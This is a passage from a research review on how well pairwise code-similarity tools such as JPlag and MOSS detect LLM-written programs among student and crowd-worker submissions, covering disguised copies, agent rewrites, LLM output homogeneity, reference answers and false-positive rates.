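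GPT-4's rewrites were harder to recover. Normalisation made almost no difference on two Java tasks, helped a little on the third and made results slightly worse on both C++ tasks. Merging added between 7 and 18 points on four tasks but less than one point on Homework 1, where it was needed most. Sağlam and Schmid attribute the difficulty to the many kinds of changes an LLM makes, even in response to the same request, whereas an automatic tool draws on a fixed list.

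Merging also raises the median score of unrelated programs by 1 to 7 points. Sağlam and Schmid consider the effect on false positives negligible, but their tests compare whole distributions, and a requester with 124,750 pairs will read only the few dozen with the highest scores. Anyone who turns merging on should at least judge each score against other scores produced with merging on, not against an old cutoff.

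*Same Same But Different* (Maisch, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) added a third defence, Nocte, which represents each program as a graph and converts equivalent constructions into a single form, for example by turning every "for" loop into a "while" loop. Nocte separated the median copy from the median unrelated pair by 76 to 92 points when the copies were disguised by the kind of automatic restructuring it was built to reverse. Its benefit was negligible against GPT-4's rewrites. Match merging did slightly better on these, but none of the three defences clearly separated them from unrelated programs.

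### Students, coding agents and newer LLMs

Most people who try to disguise a copy under time pressure do it badly. For *Criminal Minds* (Maisch, Schmid and colleagues, 2026), first-year students at KIT and at KTH in Stockholm were given a working program of about 350 lines for the game Dots and Boxes and told to make it unrecognisable. They produced 35 programs, and 15 of the 26 change logs mention an LLM. The median copy still had a similarity score of 79 percent against its source at KIT and 70 percent at KTH. Ten programs that teaching assistants had written earlier for the same task scored at most 26 percent against one another, and only three copies scored lower than that. Only one student produced a program that had low similarity and fully worked.

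The researchers chose a game that people can program in many ways, because otherwise even an obvious copy would not stand out. Their maximum score of 26 percent comes from only 45 pairs, so a pool of several hundred answers would probably contain higher scores. The volunteers were also better programmers than their classmates on average, which makes their failure stronger evidence.

Coding agents, which are LLMs that can edit files and run programs by themselves, do much better. In March 2026 the maintainer of the Python library chardet had such an agent rewrite it and released the result under a new licence. When the original author objected, the maintainer cited a maximum JPlag similarity of 1.29 percent between the old and new versions. The dispute prompted Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository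 Rewriting*, to test whether a low score shows that a rewrite is independent of the original. They had three agents rewrite six open-source Python projects from scratch, three times each, with the original code available throughout.

Of the 54 rewrites, 42 scored below 25 percent against the original, and 34 of those also passed behavioural tests. Rewrites of different projects scored up to 10.5 percent against each other, and 22 of the 54 scored no higher than that against their own source. JPlag might therefore report the chardet figure for an independent program or for one whose author had the original open.

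The scores were also erratic. One agent rewrote the same project three times with the same instructions, and the results scored 48, 2 and 39 percent. Differences between such repeat runs accounted for 61 percent of the variation in scores, while the choice of agent accounted for almost none. Two rewrites of the same project typically scored only 8 percent against each other, so comparing disguised copies with each other would not have revealed their common origin either.

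Fedorov, Monden and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks*, report more encouraging results with a different method. They compiled each Java program and reduced it to the set of short instruction sequences it contains, ignoring where in the program they occur. They had three LLMs rewrite 352 files. Their score combines the share of rewrites recognised with the share of unrelated pairs correctly cleared, with 1 being perfect. Comparing the sets with a formula much like JPlag's gave an average of 0.95, while a comparison that considered order gave 0.28. Across the methods that worked, rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini were harder to recognise (0.86) than those by Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek-V4-Flash (both 0.93).

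These figures are probably too optimistic for a requester. Fedorov and colleagues report the result for whichever threshold worked best on their own data, a practice Sağlam and Schmid warn against. The unrelated files in Fedorov and colleagues' data also came from different projects and served different purposes, whereas crowd workers all do the same task.

Moumoula and colleagues found that this difference can be decisive. The agents' rewrites used 54 percent of the outside libraries that the original used, and so did new versions that one of the researchers wrote without copying from the original. For unrelated projects, the figure was 10 percent. The comparison is rough, because there was only one such new version per project and the researcher had read the original code. But it suggests that much of what a rewrite has in common with its source may come from the task. A method that looks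 accurate on unrelated files could therefore flag many honest answers in a pool where everyone solved the same problem.

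## How alike LLM-written programs are

If no worker copies from another, a pairwise detector can catch LLM use only when several workers give the same task to the same LLM and it writes them programs similar enough to match one another.

Two workers who paste the same task description into the same LLM may get similar programs, because both programs are drawn from the same probability distribution. People who write their own programs have learned from different teachers and have different habits. The LLM's programs can still differ, because it picks each small piece at random according to how probable it is given what came before. If one program happens to begin with a class and another with a single function, much of what follows will differ too.

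The earliest evidence comes from *Fooling MOSS Detection with Pretrained Language Models* (Biderman and Raff, 2022), which found that MOSS rated programs by GPT-J, an open LLM that predates ChatGPT, as no more alike than programs people wrote independently.

### Fifty GPT-4 programs for each task

Sağlam and Schmid tested the idea directly with a stronger LLM, GPT-4. For each of three Java tasks, they gave it the description and had it write 50 programs from scratch, which make 1,225 pairs. They compared the JPlag scores of these pairs with those of pairs of student programs for the same task. The table shows both in percent.

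| Task | Student pairs, median | Student pairs, upper quartile | GPT-4 pairs, lower quartile | GPT-4 pairs, median | GPT-4 pairs, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanning tree | 0.0 | 8.8 | 18.5 | 33.1 | 52.0 |
| Social network | 5.1 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 20.1 | 32.8 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 6.1 | 10.0 | 12.5 | 20.6 | 31.5 |

GPT-4's programs were clearly more alike than the students'. On every task, about three-quarters of the pairs of GPT-4 programs had higher similarity scores than about three-quarters of the student pairs.

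A typical pair of GPT-4 programs would not look suspicious. Its similarity score on tic-tac-toe was 20.6 percent, whereas copies that first-year students had tried to disguise typically still scored 70 percent or more against their source. JPlag's match merging option raised the GPT-4 medians by 8 to 11 points, but it also raised the scores of the students' copies.

One high-scoring pair is enough to bring a GPT-4 program to a requester's attention, even if the typical pair doesn't stand out, and each GPT-4 program appears in 49 pairs with other GPT-4 programs. Sağlam and Schmid illustrate this with a pool of 220,780 pairs, which matches the tic-tac-toe task's 615 student programs and 50 GPT-4 programs. With both of JPlag's defences against disguised copying turned on, the 158 highest-scoring pairs included 90 percent of the GPT-4 programs, and the top 711 included all 50.

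Sağlam and Schmid do not say how many of those 158 pairs are false positives. At best there are none, and every pair consists of two GPT-4 programs. But 23 pairs are enough to include 45 GPT-4 programs, so as many as 135 of the 158 could be pairs of students who worked alone. Student pairs outnumber GPT-4 pairs 154 to 1 in the pool, so this would happen if just one student pair in 1,400 scored that high. The published figures are consistent with either extreme. They show that a requester who reads all 158 pairs will find most of the GPT-4 programs, but not how many innocent people the requester will suspect.

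GPT-4 also tended to write shorter programs than the students did, especially for tic-tac-toe, and sometimes left a placeholder comment in place of a method. Sağlam and Schmid suggest that the shorter code may partly explain the similarity. If so, the effect could be weaker with newer LLMs, which can complete much longer programs. The coding agents that Moumoula and colleagues tested in 2026 rewrote whole projects of up to about 10,000 lines.

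### The number of people who use the LLM

If only one worker in a pool uses an LLM, that worker's program can match only human-written answers. With n workers using an LLM, each of their programs has n − 1 other LLM-written programs to match. If any two of these programs have a 5 percent chance of scoring above the requester's cutoff, and the chances are independent, a given program matches at least one other with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ⁻¹.

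| LLM users in the pool | Pairs of LLM-written programs | Chance that a given program has a match |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 10 | 19% |
| 10 | 45 | 37% |
| 20 | 190 | 62% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 92% |

This formula doesn't include the number of people who did not use an LLM. Fifty LLM users in a pool of 665 are as likely to match one another as fifty in a pool of 100, but the larger pool also contains many more pairs of human-written programs that could score high by coincidence.

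This helps explain a result that seems to contradict Sağlam and Schmid's. Wang, Akins and colleagues (*Student Mastery or AI Deception?*, 2023) mixed student programs with ChatGPT 3.5 answers to four questions from introductory Java courses. They gave MOSS and JPlag 100 submissions at a time and varied the share of ChatGPT answers from 5 to 50 percent. Both tools caught some of the ChatGPT answers at 5 percent, but their recall (the share caught) was poor. Detection was much better at 50 percent.

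Five percent of a pool of 100 is five ChatGPT answers, so each can be matched with only four other ChatGPT answers. Sağlam and Schmid's GPT-4 programs made up a similar share of their pool, 7.5 percent, but each could be matched with 49 others. The number of LLM answers is probably the main reason the results differ.

The two studies also used different LLMs and tasks and counted successes differently. Wang and colleagues flagged a program only if it scored above a fixed cutoff, 90 percent for JPlag and 70 percent for MOSS. Those cutoffs may suit beginners' exercises, but three-quarters of the GPT-4 pairs for tic-tac-toe scored below 32 percent in JPlag's standard mode. Sağlam and Schmid had no cutoff and counted down the list from the highest score.

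Wang and colleagues flagged a program only if its closest match was an answer they knew ChatGPT had written. This made the problem easier in one respect than it is for a requester, who has no answers labeled this way unless they add reference answers to the pool.

In *ChatGPT and Cheat Detection in CS1 Using a Program Autograding System* (Vahid, Areizaga and Pang, 2023), a student acted as 20 users, each with a separate ChatGPT session, and pasted in ten small C++ tasks. With only a few simulated users, every solution seemed unique. As the number grew, ChatGPT began to repeat solutions with trivial changes, such as new variable names. The researchers used a checker based on the MOSS algorithm to count how many of the other 19 programs for the same task each program matched at 90 percent or more. Every simulated user had at least one such match on at least five of the ten tasks.

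Similarity varied widely by task. Checking each of 20 programs against the 19 others gives 380 comparisons per task. The number that reached 90 percent similarity ranged from 15 on the task with the most varied solutions, where 11 users had no match, to 199 on the task with the least varied solutions.

The matches were also clustered. On the first task, 146 of the 380 comparisons (38 percent) reached 90 percent. Four users had no match, while most of the others had ten or more. If the matches had been spread at random, almost everyone would have had one. ChatGPT evidently produced one solution often and some others rarely. The table above assumes independence, so it is too optimistic for a large pool. Adding users will expose those who received the common solution, but someone with a rare one may still have no match.

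These results have two weaknesses. Vahid and colleagues did not report how many students working alone would have matched on the same ten tasks, and that number can be large on short exercises, as Pang and Vahid found with the countdown program. The checker is also part of a product from zyBooks, and Vahid belongs to that company.

The number of LLM users depends on the size of the pool and the platform. If 50 people each wrote a program and the rates that Xu and Malkin found for survey answers applied, four people would use an LLM on Prolific (8 percent) and 42 would on Mechanical Turk (84 percent). If they all used the same LLM, and any two of their programs had the 5 percent chance of matching assumed above, each user's program would have a 14 percent chance of matching at least one other on Prolific and an 88 percent chance on Mechanical Turk. The method is therefore weakest where LLM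 use is rare, which is also where removing a few bad answers would leave the requester with a good dataset.

### Best matches and temperature

Maisch, Sağlam and colleagues (2026), in *Too Hot To Handle*, ran a much larger test in Karlsruhe. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 wrote 9,963 Java programs for four student tasks, including tic-tac-toe and the long board game. The researchers varied the temperature, which controls how random an LLM's choices are. At 0, the LLM nearly always picks the most probable continuation, and higher values make improbable ones more likely. For each task and LLM, the researchers began with 30 programs at temperature 0 and raised it in steps of 0.1 to a maximum of 2, stopping earlier if fewer than 5 percent of the programs compiled.

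For more than 99 percent of the generated programs, the best match scored higher than any pair of human programs for the same task. But the same LLM at the same temperature also produced pairs with little in common, and similarity scores often ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

This is compatible with the low medians that Sağlam and Schmid found, because a program can differ from most of the others and still have one near-twin. The best match is more relevant than the median for a requester who reads a ranked list from the top. But it depends on the number of programs, so results from a setup with 30 or so per combination apply to a pool with dozens of users of the same LLM, not to a pool with three.

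The human standard in this comparison also varies with the task, because the human datasets differ greatly in size. In Sağlam and Schmid's versions, the two short exercises have 351 and 378 student pairs, while tic-tac-toe has 188,805. It is much easier to exceed the similarity of every human pair when there are only a few hundred pairs. Maisch and colleagues do not report results separately for each task or LLM.

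About a third of the 9,963 programs did not compile, and of those that did, almost 40 percent failed at least half of their tests. That left 3,965 programs that a cheating worker might plausibly submit. Of these, 95 (2.4 percent) had no match above the human maximum and so would have escaped notice by this standard.

Those 95 programs came from all the tasks and LLMs and from across the temperature range, so no single setting reliably avoids a match. Raising the temperature mostly made programs worse. Compilation rates fell steadily and then collapsed for the two GPT models. They fell more slowly for DeepSeek-V3, whose interface scales down high temperatures. Most workers couldn't raise the temperature anyway, because ordinary chat apps rarely offer that setting.

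Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, also found that temperature has a limited effect on similarity. They sampled 200 Python programs per task from Qwen3-4B, a small open LLM, and used JPlag to measure how similar the programs were. On short functions, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowered the average similarity from 70 to 58 percent, but the share of correct programs also fell.

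### Different LLMs and different training

Crowd workers do not all use the same LLM, which affects how alike their programs are. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity of programs written by twelve LLMs, including GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, for 224 programming problems. It used CodeBLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that combines shared wording, syntax tree structure and the way data move through the program. In C++, programs by the same LLM averaged 0.76 against one another, while programs by different LLMs averaged 0.55. The gap was similar in the other four languages.

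CodeBLEU scores aren't comparable with JPlag's, and the study has no human-written pairs as a baseline. But its results suggest that a mixture of LLMs makes detection considerably harder. If 40 workers each submit one program and all use the same LLM, all 780 pairs of programs share an LLM. If the workers are split evenly among four LLMs, only 180 pairs do, and each program has nine others from the same LLM instead of 39.

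The LLMs also differed in how similar each one's programs were to one another. Gemma 3's programs scored 0.88 and Qwen2.5's 0.67, with no clear relation to LLM size. Programs from stronger LLMs tended to be less similar to those from other LLMs, while weaker LLMs used the same generic patterns. If that trend continues, matches between users of different LLMs will become rarer as LLMs improve.

The wording of the prompt mattered much less. Nogueira and colleagues compared a plain prompt with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one that asked for an unconventional solution. Programs written under the same kind of prompt had similarity scores only 0.02 to 0.03 higher than programs written under different kinds. This helps requesters, because workers will word their prompts differently. The finding may not hold for workers who ask for a specific design or give the LLM existing code.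 In a small test by Moumoula and colleagues, five agents rewrote the same project. Their programs had a median similarity to the original of 64 percent when the prompt asked them to keep its layout and 22 percent when it asked for a new design.

Training also affects how alike an LLM's programs are. Developers often improve an LLM's programming with reinforcement learning, in which the LLM writes many programs, a computer runs them against tests, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Le Bronnec and colleagues trained three small LLMs this way and compared the results on three sets of tasks. Rewarding only correctness made programs more alike in 57 percent of comparisons with the LLM before this training and less alike in 36 percent, though the average change was small. After this training, homogeneity ranged from about 45 to 70 percent, depending on the LLM and the tasks.

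That is much higher than the typical similarity of GPT-4's programs in Sağlam and Schmid's test, but Le Bronnec and colleagues used many very short tasks and did not measure human programs. In one of their examples, two functions that find the largest value in a list scored 68 percent even though one used a loop and the other built a new list first. People's solutions to such a task might score nearly as high.

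The researchers then added a reward for programs that JPlag found dissimilar. Compared with training for correctness alone, this reduced Qwen3-8B's homogeneity on short functions from 70 to 7 percent and raised the share of programs correct on the first try from 79 to 90 percent. An LLM can therefore write correct programs that hardly resemble one another. Developers also have a reason to want this variety, since an LLM that tries different approaches is more likely to solve a hard problem in several attempts. A future version of a popular LLM could lose the similarity that pairwise detection relies on, even if nobody set out to evade a detector.

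### How varied people's programs are

People's solutions still seem to be more varied than LLMs'. In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) had 24 LLMs each write 50 C++ solutions to 1,000 competition problems. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which works like a count of distinct solutions. The score is 1 if all the programs are the same, and 2 if half follow one approach and half a completely different one. Human solutions averaged 14.3. The most varied LLM, Gemini 3.8 Flash, reached 4.8, even though the researchers had about twice as many solutions from each LLM as from people.

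Jangra and Muresan chose problems that people had solved in clearly different ways, so the gap is probably smaller on routine tasks. Their score is also meant to capture differences between algorithms, while JPlag compares tokens. Two programs can use the same algorithm but share few long runs of tokens.

In the same study, instructions and settings designed to produce variety brought LLMs up to about 70 percent of the human score. Combining the solutions of all 24 LLMs was less effective than using one LLM with the right instructions, because the LLMs tended towards the approach that was also more popular among people. A person who solves a task in the most conventional way may therefore resemble the LLM users in the pool, and a cluster of similar programs could contain several people who used an LLM and one who did not.

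*code_transformed* (2025) suggests that such mixed clusters may be uncommon, at least for competition problems. It reports low similarity between human solutions and programs that LLMs wrote from the problem description alone. Similarity was higher when the LLM was also given a human solution. These findings do not necessarily conflict with Jangra and Muresan's, since an LLM could use a popular algorithm but write it in its own style. They also confirm that a detector is unlikely to flag a lone LLM user for matching human answers.

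Nearly all of these measurements concern programs that came straight from an LLM, but many workers will edit the output or use an LLM for only part of the task. *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved programming problems with or without an LLM. With an LLM, the average distance between their solutions was 45 percent smaller, as measured by a model that turns code into vectors. Some of the similarity can therefore remain when a person is involved. However, two researchers who read the solutions found the same number of unique ideas in both groups, which suggests that the LLM narrowed how people usually solved a problem more than the range of ideas they came up with.

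### LLM-written programs that match nothing

Racovan, May and colleagues (2026) argue against pairwise detection in *Argus* because an LLM writes new code for each user, and this code need not resemble anything in the pool. They teach C programming at Purdue University and built a program that looks for untaught language features, unusual style and large blocks of code that appear suddenly in a student's saved work. In spring 2026, they flagged 267 of 584 students for LLM use after staff had reviewed the suspicious cases. In the same course, MOSS found only about two or three suspicious pairs per assignment, far fewer than in earlier years.

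The course had 13 assignments, so if each of the 267 students used an LLM only once, the average assignment would have about 20 users. Many students were flagged more than once, so the true average is higher. Twenty users make 190 pairs, and if each pair had a 5 percent chance of matching, nine or ten would match on average. Even if every suspicious pair at Purdue came from LLM use, the match rate there was well below 5 percent.

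There are several possible reasons. The students could use any LLM and edit its code, while the laboratory tests used unedited programs from one LLM at a time. Staff were looking for students who had copied from each other, and may have dismissed similarities that did not fit that pattern. MOSS's default limit on common passages may have hidden some matches, and Racovan and colleagues do not say whether they changed it. Some of the flagged students may not have used an LLM, although as a group they did much worse than their classmates in supervised exams.

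Large programs by current agents further support the sceptics. When Moumoula and colleagues had agents rewrite Python projects, most of the results scored below 25 percent similarity to the original, even though the agents had access to it. Even with identical instructions, in 7 of the 18 combinations of agent and project, at least one of the three rewrites scored below 25 percent and at least one scored above. The instructions asked for a completely new architecture, which few workers would request. The projects were also much longer than most student exercises, and a longer program gives an LLM more opportunities to make different choices.

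The laboratory results thus apply best when dozens of people paste the same moderately sized task into the same LLM and submit what it returns. The Purdue results come from conditions closer to crowd work, but without a similarity score for each pair of programs, they cannot show whether the LLM-written programs were dissimilar or whether MOSS and the staff missed them. Running JPlag on only the flagged submissions for each assignment and comparing their scores with those from the 2020 and 2022 classes would do much to answer this question.

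## Tasks with few answers, and comparison with reference answers

The results so far come from pools with dozens or hundreds of answers to the same task, but an annotation job usually has many items with a handful of answers each. Korn and Welty (2026) write in *Building better AI benchmarks* that most researchers use only one to five raters per item, and argue that subjective questions often need more than ten. Human results on coding tests also come from few attempts. Kwa and colleagues timed three or four attempts at each of their shortest tasks, and estimated the times for some longer tasks that had no successful attempts.

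### Items with two LLM-written answers

A pairwise detector can find LLM-written answers only if an item has at least two of them. Suppose each worker independently has a 30 percent chance of using the same LLM. If an item has three answers, the chance that none is LLM-written is 0.7³, or 34.3 percent, and the chance that exactly one is LLM-written is 3 × 0.3 × 0.7², or 44.1 percent. That leaves about a 22 percent chance of two or more.

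If any two LLM-written answers again have a 5 percent chance of matching, each other worker on the item has a 0.3 × 0.05 = 1.5 percent chance of submitting an answer that matches a given LLM-written one.

| Answers per item | Chance of at least two LLM-written answers | Chance that a given LLM-written answer matches another |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 22% | 3% |
| 5 | 47% | 6% |
| 10 | 85% | 13% |
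| 300 | nearly 100% | 99% |

The last row describes a large programming class, and its 99 percent is optimistic because real matches tend to cluster. Adding more items does not make up for having few answers to each. A job with 1,000 items and three answers to each would contain about 900 LLM-written answers, but only about 270 pairs of these would be for the same item. Thirteen or fourteen of those pairs would match, so at most 28 of the 900 answers would be flagged.

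### Adding reference answers

When an item has too few answers to compare with each other, the requester can also give the task to an LLM and compare each worker's answer with the LLM's. These reference answers make a comparison possible even if only one worker answered the item. The requester adds them to the pool as if workers had submitted them, then looks only at pairs of one worker's answer and one reference answer.

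Submitting the references as supplied code would make MOSS and JPlag discard the matches the requester is looking for. With a dozen similar references, MOSS's default limit on common passages would also hide those matches.

Requesters can also use the scores between references to judge whether the method suits a task. If a new LLM answer rarely resembles the existing references, a worker's pasted LLM answer probably won't either, and the method is not worth using.

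In *Using pseudo-AI submissions for detecting AI-generated code*, Bashir (2025) tested this approach with 43 students in an introductory course. For each of two C assignments, the students submitted one program of their own and one from an LLM, and they earned bonus marks if the LLM's program did not resemble Bashir's ChatGPT references. Bashir compared the programs using Dolos, a detector that also works from syntax trees. The maximum similarity to the references was about 25 percent for the students' own programs and 87 or 88 percent for the LLM-written ones. The LLM-written program with the lowest maximum similarity, 82 percent, came from a student who had told the LLM to use only two-dimensional arrays.

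The gap is likely to be smaller in a requester's data. Bashir found that students wrote long-winded conditions, used unclear names and left old code in their files, while ChatGPT's programs were compact and used newer features of the language. Most of these are differences between beginners and experienced programmers. METR hires professionals, whose unaided programs could therefore score well above 25 percent. Bashir also reports an accuracy of more than 96 percent, but doesn't give the cutoff used.

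The method depends on LLM code reaching the requester largely unchanged. Shao, Feijóo-García and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Prompt-Level Trajectories to Understand Student Learning with AI in Programming Education*, could check this because students had to submit their LLM conversations along with their programs. In a 50-minute class at Purdue University, the students completed a partly written number-guessing game in Python and were free to use an LLM. Of 146 students, 119 submitted the LLM's code verbatim, 6 made only superficial edits, 5 fixed or integrated it, 6 changed it substantially, and 10 submitted code with little or no overlap.

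Most of these programs would therefore be easy to match if a requester had the right reference. But a requester has to guess at the code a worker received, whereas a chat log contains that exact code. Only 59 of the students stopped after one prompt, so the final code often came from a longer exchange that a requester would be unlikely to reproduce. Shao and colleagues also compared the programs by hand rather than with a detector, and the students had no reason to disguise anything.

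Workers who break a rule against using LLMs have a reason to disguise the code. In *An Embedding-Based Approach for Identifying LLM-Generated Code in Student Assignments*, Gacek surveyed 50 computer science students in Kraków. Nearly all used LLMs for programming tasks, and two-thirds of those who did said they altered the code to avoid detection. The most common change was removing comments, and about half of those who altered the code renamed variables. JPlag ignores both changes. About half made other manual changes, often to the structure or style, which could lower a similarity score.

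### Which LLMs, which prompts and how many samples

The reference answers should come from the LLMs that workers are likely to use, in the versions available during the job. Among the LLM users in Gacek's survey, 98 percent used OpenAI's GPT models, 54 percent DeepSeek and 42 percent Gemini. Many evidently used more than one, so references from a single LLM would miss some LLM-written answers. The survey is from 2025 and covers one university, so a requester would do better to ask their own workers which LLMs they used, perhaps after the job and with a promise that the answer won't affect their pay.

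The task text is the best guess at the prompt to use when generating reference answers. In Shao and colleagues' logs, 123 students gave the LLM the supplied code and 92 gave it the full instructions, while only 14 described the task in their own words. Small changes in wording may not matter much. Bashir tried 14 prompts, which fell into five groups. One group included the plain request, a request to write like a novice and a request for long code, yet the resulting programs were at least 72 percent similar to one another. Bashir concludes that one reference from each group is enough.

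Requests for extra features had a larger effect. When Bashir asked ChatGPT to add features such as a menu or file handling, the average maximum similarity to the references fell to 42 percent. Telling ChatGPT to remove anything the task did not require brought it back to 90 percent. Bashir tested this removal step only on LLM-written programs, and an LLM that edits a person's program may also make it look more like the LLM's own work.

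Using more reference answers can catch more LLM-written answers, but it can also flag more unaided ones. If an unaided answer has probability p of scoring above the cutoff against one reference by chance, its probability of doing so against at least one of m references is at most mp, because the chance that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. The table assumes that p is 0.1 percent and that an LLM-written answer has a 5 percent chance of matching any one reference, independently of the others.

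| References per item | LLM-written answers that match at least one | Unaided answers that match at least one, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 2% |
| 50 | 92% | 5% |

In a job with 2,000 unaided answers, comparing each answer with 50 references instead of one could raise the expected number of false positives from 2 to 100.

The gap between the real figures and the table depends on how much the references differ. Fifty copies of one program would flag no more innocent people or LLM users than a single copy. A requester who keeps only references that differ from one another gets most of the benefit with fewer references.

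Covering four LLMs with 20 references each takes 80 programs per item, or 80,000 for a job with 1,000 items, and the false positive rate could be as high as 8 percent. To guarantee a rate of 0.1 percent from the formula, the requester would have to set the cutoff so high that only 1 unaided answer in 80,000 would reach it against any given reference, and many LLM-written answers would not reach it either.

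### The range of human scores

The requester can avoid relying on the formula by scoring answers to the same task from people known to have worked alone. Each answer's score is its similarity to the closest reference, so the distribution of scores already reflects how many references there are and how much they overlap. A worker's score is suspicious only if few or none of these answers score at least as high.

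*The Clash of Codes* (Zuzarte-Reis, Tajdini and Verano Merino, 2026), the largest classroom study of this kind, shows how hard the scores are to interpret without that range. It analysed 1,614 submissions to three assignments in an introductory Python course at a Dutch university, from one class in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, and another in 2024. The study used JPlag to compare students' submissions within each class, and to compare the 2024 submissions with solutions by ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.0.

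| Assignment | Share with an identical match in the class, 2022 | Same, 2024 | Median similarity to the closer LLM solution, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: arithmetic | 48% | 52% | 64% |
| 2: functions and files | 61% | 1% | 19% |
| 3: classes and inheritance | 0% | 1% | 51% |

On the second assignment, the share of students whose program JPlag scored as identical to a classmate's fell by 60 percentage points. (The paper's abstract has this as a 60 percent decrease, but the relative decrease is 98 percent.) Students may have stopped copying from one another and turned to LLMs, but this is also the assignment on which the 2024 programs least resembled the LLM solutions. The students' LLMs may have given them quite different code, or something else may have changed between the two years. Zuzarte-Reis and colleagues had no record of who used an LLM and make no causal claim.

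Similarity to the LLM solutions depended on the complexity of the task, but it did not consistently rise or fall with difficulty. Zuzarte-Reis and colleagues suggest that similarity was high on the first assignment because there are few ways to write such a simple program, and on the third because students took guidance from LLMs on a complex one. The explanation for the third assignment is untested, because they did not compare the 2022 programs with the LLM solutions to see how similar unaided students' work would be. If the 2022 median were also around 50 percent, the 2024 figure would be no evidence of LLM use, whereas a 2022 median of 20 percent would make it strong evidence.

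Similarity between students on the third assignment also rose, from a median best match of 42 percent in 2022 to 69 percent in 2024, as would be expected if many students had used the same few LLMs. The pool nearly doubled, from 143 programs to 275, and a student's best match tends to rise with the number of classmates, but the larger pool is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

Gacek also had no range of scores from programs known to be human-written. Gacek's system turns each program into a vector and measures its similarity to LLM solutions and rewrites of those solutions. A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. On one graph problem, most comparisons with 102 student programs scored between 0.84 and 0.94. Gacek set the cutoff at 0.94 after looking at these scores, without labels for which students had used an LLM. Gacek recommends treating a high score only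 as a reason to look more closely.

The easiest way to find the range of similarity scores that people get without an LLM is to use answers written before LLMs were available. Bashir compared student programs from 2016 and 2017 with ChatGPT's and found a maximum similarity of 18 percent on tasks of more than 15 lines and 48 percent on shorter ones. A cutoff of 40 percent would be reasonable for the longer tasks but would flag unaided programs on the shorter ones. Some of these maxima are averages over many programs, so individual students may have scored higher.

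*The Illusion of Safety* (2026), which compares the security of C++ programs written by people and LLMs, takes its human programs from a 2021 collection of competition solutions. It notes that their age makes AI assistance less likely but does not rule it out, and that the LLMs may have seen the tasks and solutions in training. An LLM that has memorised popular human solutions would produce reference answers that resemble honest work. Newer benchmarks that avoid this problem, such as LiveCodeBench, lack human solutions to the same tasks. Requesters can therefore seldom get trustworthy human answers and trustworthy reference answers for the same tasks, since the former come from old tasks and the latter from new ones.

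For a new task, the alternative is to pay some people to work under supervision. They should be about as skilled as the other workers, but matching programmers this way is becoming difficult because many now refuse to work without AI. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, to improve compliance in its own research.

A small supervised group also leaves the false positive rate uncertain. If none of 30 supervised answers reaches the cutoff, the true rate could still be almost 10 percent (at 95 percent confidence). With 300 answers, that upper limit falls to about 1 percent. Few requesters could afford 300 supervised answers to every task, but they could combine results from similar tasks if they first express each score relative to the human average for its task.

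### Averaging over a worker's items

When one answer tells a requester little, 20 answers by the same worker may tell them more. In one dataset that Korn and Welty used, 17,280 people labelled 107,620 social media comments, so the average person labelled at least six. The requester again has to subtract the average human score for each task. Otherwise, a worker given simple arithmetic tasks would look more suspicious than one given harder tasks.

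Suppose unaided workers' scores vary around the task average with a standard deviation of 12 points, and using an LLM adds 15 points on average. If the scores are normally distributed, about one unaided answer in ten will score as high as a typical LLM-written one. Now suppose each worker answers 16 items and the variation is independent from item to item. The standard deviation of an unaided worker's mean score is then 12/√16, or 3 points, so a worker who always uses an LLM will have a mean score about five standard deviations above the unaided average.

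Some people's ordinary style is close to an LLM's, so their scores will be high on every item. If an unaided worker's scores on any two items correlate at 0.25, the standard deviation of the mean over 16 items is 12 × √(0.25 + 0.75/16), or about 6.5 points. About 1 unaided worker in 90 would then average as high as a typical LLM user. Adding more items could not reduce the standard deviation below 6 points. The requester should therefore compare a worker's mean with the means of known people over a similar number of items, not rely on the square root rule.

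Individual habits have a similar effect on ratings. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) used simulations to estimate how many people should rate each item to compare AI systems reliably. For one dataset of chatbot conversations, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 when the simulation accounted for each rater's behaviour across items.

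Averaging works best on workers who use an LLM all the time. In the example above, a worker who uses one for 4 of 16 items raises their mean by less than 4 points, which is well within the normal range. Averaging also requires many answers per worker, and people who spend hours on each programming task may complete only a few.

### Crowdsourced answers and coding tests

No published study appears to have tested MOSS or JPlag on answers from crowd workers or human evaluators. Requesters may have run such tests without publishing them, since papers often leave out how researchers checked their data. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) used an LLM to extract such details from 1,603 language-processing papers. The papers gave information about annotator training for only 19 percent of the annotation tasks, and studies that evaluated AI models reported quality checks less often than those that created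 datasets.

The closest published work with crowd workers concerns prose. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) used similarity to measure how far an LLM's suggestions influenced what participants on Prolific wrote. The suggestions appeared in the study's own interface, so the researchers knew which text to compare with. They banned outside LLMs, which would have spoiled the measurement. To enforce the ban, they examined pasted content and completion times by hand, and concluded that much of the pasted content probably came from outside LLMs.

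Other requesters combine several obstacles and checks. For *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), 161 people on Prolific rated answers to requests for advice. The researchers disabled copy-and-paste and excluded anyone who spent less than 15 seconds on more than half of the rating screens. They also ran an LLM-text classifier on the written comments. It flagged very few, but they warn that such classifiers can be unreliable.

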